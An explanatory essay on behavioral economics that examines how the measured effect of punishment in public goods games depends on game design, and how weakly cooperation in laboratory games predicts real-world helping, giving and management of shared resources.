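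The measured effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Those are the extremes of 20 comparisons, each with only a few groups, so chance must have exaggerated the range. But Alsobay and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the variation in the measured effects reflects real differences between versions, so the effect does depend on the design.

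An example shows why it can change sign. Suppose that punishment always makes each player contribute 4 more units a round. Each player spends one unit a round on punishing in the first three rounds and a tenth of a unit a round after that, as the threat becomes enough to keep contributions up. Each unit spent also takes 3 from its target, so punishment costs 4 units per player in each early round and 0.4 in each later one. The extra contributions earn each player $4(nm - 1)$ a round.

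| Group size | Return | Rounds | Gain from extra contributions | Cost of punishment | Net effect per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 12 | 12.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 24 | 14.8 | +9.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 14.8 | −6.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 10 | 56 | 14.8 | +41.2 |

An experimenter who ran only the first game would report that punishment does slight harm, and one who ran only the last would strongly recommend it, though both would have measured correctly. In these examples players respond to punishment the same way in every game, but real players do not. For instance, punishment can hardly raise contributions in a group that already contributes nearly everything.

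The effect of each feature also depends on the others. In the experiment, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether players could talk. Varying only the number of rounds would not reveal this. Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help, followed by whether the money started in the pot or in players' own accounts. Statistical models that Alsobay and colleagues fitted to their data predicted the results of new versions better than experts or laypeople did.

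Other results depend on the design of the experiment, as those on punishment do. List cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues that used different designs, with thousands of participants, to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. The variation in the true effect between designs was about 1.6 times the typical sampling error. He also cites a review by Holzmeister and colleagues, who found that differences in design and analysis mattered more than differences between populations, and that allowing for them roughly doubled the uncertainty of a typical estimate. A narrow confidence interval from one game is therefore a poor guide to how well the effect would hold in another.

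Sampling many designs can show which features change an effect and whether its direction stays the same across them. Here the direction held on average for contributions but not for earnings, so the earnings result fails Kessler and Vesterlund's weaker condition even within the laboratory. The method cannot show the effect of features that no version included. All 7,100 participants chose to join an online study, and the 14 features did not include friendship between players, a long shared history or the size of the stakes. The second wave drew its versions from the same ranges as the first, so it tested forecasts for other online games rather than for villages or workplaces.

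Punishment that raises cooperation in the laboratory may not do so in the field. In *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop 2011), players mostly punished those who did not cooperate, as laboratory players do. But de Melo and Piaggio (2012) report that cooperation in that experiment did not change significantly. If cooperating meant giving up something the players enjoyed, a fine large enough to work when only tokens are at stake may have been too small.

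## Do people who cooperate in the laboratory cooperate outside it?

The fishermen who gave up tokens but not fish show that average cooperation can differ between a game and real life. A game can still identify cooperative people, even when it overstates how much everyone gives, if the players who contribute the most tokens also help most elsewhere. Researchers test this by correlating people's choices in a game with something they do outside it. A correlation of 1 means the game predicts the outside behavior perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

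### Five requests outside a laboratory door

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared people's choices in several games with several of their real decisions. An earlier version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), describes the procedure in detail. In London, 363 people, mostly current and former students, came to a laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day they reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving blood or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, ultimatum and trust games and a four-person public goods game with a return of 0.5. Each game had £10 at stake, and the experimenters paid them for one game drawn at random.

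On the third day, participants did an unrelated task and received their £30 fee in notes and small change. They left one at a time, about three minutes apart, and a research assistant outside the door asked each of them for one of five favors.

| Request | People asked | Share who agreed | Correlation with public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help carry two light boxes | 50 | 88% | 0.14 |
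| Lend a phone for a call | 44 | 70% | −0.04 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.03 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.02 |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | −0.08 |

Comparing the eight kinds of decision in the games with the five requests gives 40 correlations. Only one was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. This was a correlation of 0.54, among roughly 30 people, between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. According to the London School of Economics, where the experiment took place, it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

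Most of these 40 results are weak evidence on their own. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Nearly everyone agreed to carry the boxes, so there was little variation to predict. The three requests for money are more informative together. Among those 180 people, the correlation between giving and contributions to the public good was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.13. The environmental charity is the most informative single case, because giving to it is itself a contribution to a public good.

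The games predicted questionnaire scores slightly better. Public goods contributions correlated at 0.14 with the total score, and the highest correlation for any decision was 0.20. But the games together never explained more than 7% of the variation in scores, and contributions had no correlation with the three questions about money.

### Small studies that found a link and large ones that did not

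Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that in that analysis, the average correlation between behavior in the games and behavior outside them was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. Among papers that reported a significant link, the average correlation was 0.27.

The 2015 version lists each of these studies with its sample. The table shows most of those that used a public goods game to compare individuals.

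| People | Number | Behavior outside the game | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Munich | 20 | Speed at a shared library task | Yes |
| Shrimp fishermen in Japan | 27 | Size of the catch | Yes |
| Fishermen in Brazil | 114 | Size of holes in traps and nets | Yes |
| Fishermen in Brazil | 143 | Prices and lasting trade relations | Yes |
| Residents of a poor area of Dallas | 190 | Gifts to local charities | Yes |
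| Villagers in Sierra Leone | 99 | Attitudes to illegal logging, mining and hunting | No |
| Students in Zurich | 188 | Gifts to an environmental charity | No |
| Villagers in central India | 413 | Taking an equal share of salt | No |
| Villagers in Sierra Leone | 453 | Attitudes to funding a village project | No |
| Borrowers in Peru | 864 | Saving and repaying loans | No |
| Residents of six Latin American capitals | 3,109 | Taking part in social organizations | No |

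Every study that found a link had fewer than 200 participants, while all four studies with more than 400 found none. If the true correlation were modest but real, larger samples should find it more often. Selective publication produces the opposite pattern, because a small study can reach significance only with a large correlation, and the studies that find one by luck are the ones that get published. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that this bias is unusually strong here because no agreed rule connects a game to a real situation. A researcher who finds no link can therefore conclude that they picked the wrong situation and not publish the result.

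Sample size may not fully explain the differences in results, because the outside behaviors differ too. The larger studies often relied on what people told an interviewer about their attitudes or memberships, which corresponds only loosely to contributing tokens in a game. The last column is also open to argument, since Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020), in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, cite the Japanese fishing study among those that found no effect.

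### Forests and fishing nets

The most convincing links come from people whose livelihood depends on a shared resource. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied 114 Brazilian fishermen who fish from a common lake. Each chooses the size of the holes in his shrimp traps and fishing nets. Small holes catch more today, while large ones let young animals escape and grow, which benefits everyone on the lake. Their situation resembles a public goods game, and the fishermen's choices in such a game were related to the size of the holes in their equipment.

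*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) compared groups instead of individuals, using 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest together. The researchers used a game to find how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, a survey to record how much time people spent monitoring the forest, and the forest's condition to measure the outcome. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better. The survey suggests that this was because conditional cooperators spent their own time monitoring the forest to make others cooperate.

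A forest in good condition could also turn people into conditional cooperators, because members who have seen their neighbors keep the rules have reason to expect cooperation in a game. The comparison of groups is consistent with causation in either direction. Later work makes the enforcement explanation more believable. Rustagi, in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, finds effects on young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not on conifers, which cattle avoid. The effects are largest for the species that cattle damage most. A general difference between prosperous and poor groups would probably affect conifers too. He concludes that cooperation needs both formal rules and civic-minded members who enforce them, so a game score alone would not be enough to predict a forest's condition.

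The forest and fishing studies also measure longer-term behavior than the London experiment does. The state of a forest reflects years of decisions by many people, and a fisherman who knots a net uses the same mesh for a long time. Whether someone drops a pound into a bucket on the way out of a building depends on mood, hurry and whether they like the collector.

### What noise does to a correlation

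Such accidents weaken a correlation just as random variation in the game does. The reliability of a score $X$, written $\rho_X$, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. With noise on both sides, the correlation shrinks by the square root of each reliability:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}$$

If a game has reliability 0.4 and an outside act has reliability 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 between them will appear as $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.12}$, or 0.17. With the same reliabilities, the average of 0.14 in the earlier studies would imply a true correlation of 0.40. The upper end of the London interval for donations, 0.13, would still allow a true correlation of up to about 0.37.

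But researchers can use the same formula to excuse almost any weak correlation, because assuming a low enough reliability turns a correlation of 0.05 into a respectable one. They therefore need separate evidence of the reliability, such as repeated measurements of the same people. Random guessing lowers reliability, and so does misunderstanding the game if the misunderstanding changes from one choice to the next.

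The corrected correlation of 0.40 is between people's general tendencies to cooperate in the laboratory and outside it. An employer or a charity would want to predict one act from one game. Both are noisy measures of those tendencies, so the correlation between them is 0.14.

### Eight choices instead of one

Averaging several measurements of the same thing cancels some of the error. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, tried this with first-year psychology students in Belgium, of whom 178 passed the attention checks. Each student played eight one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, eight public goods games and eight commons dilemmas. In a commons dilemma, four players decide how much to take from a shared pool, and the experimenter multiplies what is left and divides it among them. The payoffs varied between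 games, each unit was worth one cent, and students saw no results until they had played all the games.

The students also answered questions on twelve kinds of helpful behavior. Some questions came close to real decisions, such as whether to give their name and address to register as a blood donor. Others were about past donations, recycling or activism. Haesevoets and colleagues combined the twelve into a single score.

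If one choice has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ similar choices has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The team reported the reliability of the eight-choice averages, and this formula, run backwards, gives the reliability of a single choice.

| | Reliability of one choice | Reliability of eight | Correlation of one choice with helpful behavior | Correlation of eight |
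|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Averaging helped most in the prisoner's dilemma because a single yes-or-no choice gives little information about a person. A public goods contribution can take many values, and students already gave similar answers from one game to the next, so seven further choices added little. Part of that consistency may be spurious, because a student who misreads the payoffs will probably make the same mistake eight times within a few minutes, and the formula counts a repeated mistake as a real difference between people.

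Scores in the commons dilemma were reliable, so noise cannot explain why they hardly correlated with anything. They did not even correlate much with the questions about the environment, the area in which people most often invoke the commons. Their correlation with one set of environmental habits was 0.09, compared with 0.26 for the public goods game, whose link to the environment is less direct. Evidently, a game that shares a payoff structure with a real problem does not necessarily predict how people behave in it.

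Averaging the outside behaviors also raised the correlation. The eight-choice public goods score correlated 0.17 on average with each of the twelve behaviors and 0.28 with their combined score, with a 95% interval for the latter from about 0.14 to 0.41. Nearly all the behavior was self-reported, and students who like to think of themselves as generous may both contribute more and remember more good deeds, which would raise the correlation even if they didn't actually help more. So the Belgian result, about twice the usual 0.14, probably overstates what averaging can achieve.

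### Making the game look like the request

Wang and Navarro-Martinez instead changed the game, making a dictator game more and more like a street collection. A few days after playing, each participant left a second session with €15 in cash and crossed a university square, where a woman with a charity bucket asked for a donation. Some weeks later, everyone received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

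| What participants did in the laboratory | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Divided €5 with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Divided €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, with money they had earned | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, face to face with a collector | 0.65 | 0.03 |

About a hundred people took part at each stage. Participants who had skipped the games gave about the same amounts in the square, so playing did not influence the donations.

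The big jump came when people had to earn the money by typing strings of symbols. When the experimenters provided the money, only 15% gave the charity nothing, but more than half gave nothing in the square. Those who later walked past the bucket without giving had given an average of €1.96 of their €5. Free money evidently hid the difference between people who give and people who don't, at least for gifts. The experiment did not include a social dilemma.

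In the last version, a woman with a bucket asked for money at the laboratory door, which is nearly the same act as donating in the square a few days later. The correlation of 0.65 is therefore roughly how well people's behavior in one situation predicts their behavior in that same situation. By the formula, it also implies that the reliability of the street donations was at least $0.65^2$, or 0.42. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to the 0.21 found with the ordinary dictator game, the game's reliability would have to be 0.1 or less. More likely, dividing free money with a student and giving earned money to a charity are partly different behaviors.

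Donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering were also almost unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people, so no single game could predict both well. Five standard personality traits and four measures of empathy predicted these behaviors no better than the ordinary dictator game did, with no correlation above 0.15 in size. The games' poor record is therefore partly due to the difficulty of predicting any one act from any one test.

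If a game predicts only situations that resemble it, researchers need to decide in advance which situations those are. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the leading economics journals to see whether researchers agreed. Of these, 34 named real settings where their games should apply, 46 different settings in all. Among the nine that named settings for a public goods game, three mentioned the design of pay and penalties, three mentioned teamwork, and only one mentioned environmental policy, although the best field evidence comes from forests and fisheries. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also surveyed experimental economists and used their answers to list settings for future tests. A researcher who tests a game in one of these settings and finds no link can no longer blame the choice of setting.

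### The same person in two games

Behavior in a game is unlikely to predict behavior outside the laboratory if it does not predict behavior in another game. Mullett and colleagues tested the link between games with 114 people online, using pairs of tasks with the same payoffs. In a four-person public goods game, people said how much they would give if the other three gave all 20 of their points. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could only cooperate, which paid 28 points, the same as giving 20, or defect, which paid 37.75 points, the same as giving 5. Each point was worth 5 pence.

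Of the 60 people who gave all 20 points in the public goods game, 47% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma that followed, compared with 13% of the 24 who gave 5 or less. Across all versions of the tasks, 28% of responses were clear reversals, where someone preferred the cooperative option in one format and the selfish option in the other. These reversals do not mean that people chose at random, since those who gave everything in the first game cooperated more often in the second than those who gave little. But even with identical payoffs and only minutes between the tasks, people who had given everything were about as likely to defect as to cooperate.

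Mullett and colleagues also used some payoffs that made giving profitable once other people gave enough, and some that made it profitable only when nobody else gave. People's contributions under one set of payoffs predicted their choices under a different set about as well as under the same set. The researchers infer that people have a general inclination to cooperate, and that the way a task presents the choice then makes them more or less likely to do so. The London games also suggest a general inclination, since public goods contributions correlated at 0.36 with gifts in the dictator game and at 0.25 to 0.34 with decisions to send or return money in the trust game.

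Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) called this inclination the "cooperative phenotype". They found that people's decisions in different cooperation games were correlated, as were decisions made months apart. A tendency that lasts for months is worth measuring, but a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A one-off choice with the reliability of the Belgian prisoner's dilemma, 0.33, could correlate at most 0.58 with behavior outside the laboratory, even if that behavior were measured without error and depended only on the tendency to cooperate.

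### Predicting a person and predicting a group

The correlations are easier to judge when converted to the share of people above the median in a game who are also above the median outside it. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ gives a share of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

| Measure | Correlation | Above the median outside, among those above it in the game |
|---|---|---|
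| No information | 0 | 50% |
| Average of earlier studies | 0.14 | 54% |
| Eight choices against twelve behaviors | 0.28 | 59% |
| Nearly the same act a few days earlier | 0.65 | 73% |

Donations do not follow a bell curve, so the last row is rough, but the first two are accurate enough for ordinary cases. An employer who hired people based on one anonymous public goods game would do barely better than by choosing at random. A score averaged over many choices can support research on what cooperative people have in common, because a large sample can reveal a weak correlation. The correlation is still too weak for decisions about one person. Those decisions need a test that closely resembles the behavior in question, and a record of the person's past behavior in that situation would usually work just as well.

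Groups can be easier to predict than individuals, because errors cancel within them. If a tenth of the variation in a game lies between groups and the rest between members of the same group, the formula for repeated measurements gives the average of 30 members a reliability of 0.77 as a measure of the group, far higher than that of a single choice as a measure of a person. If only a hundredth lies between groups, the reliability falls to 0.23. Researchers should check how much groups differ before ranking them. The Honduran villages would have been poor candidates for ranking, because very little of the unexplained variation lay between villages.

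Where groups differ and the outside task is managing a shared resource that the game resembles, as in Ethiopia, the mix of types in a group can help forecast which groups will do it well. The mix cannot identify which members will patrol, because the group differences Rustagi and Engel found could exist even if no individual's game score predicted that person's hours in the forest. The evidence also covers only groups facing the same problem in the same region.
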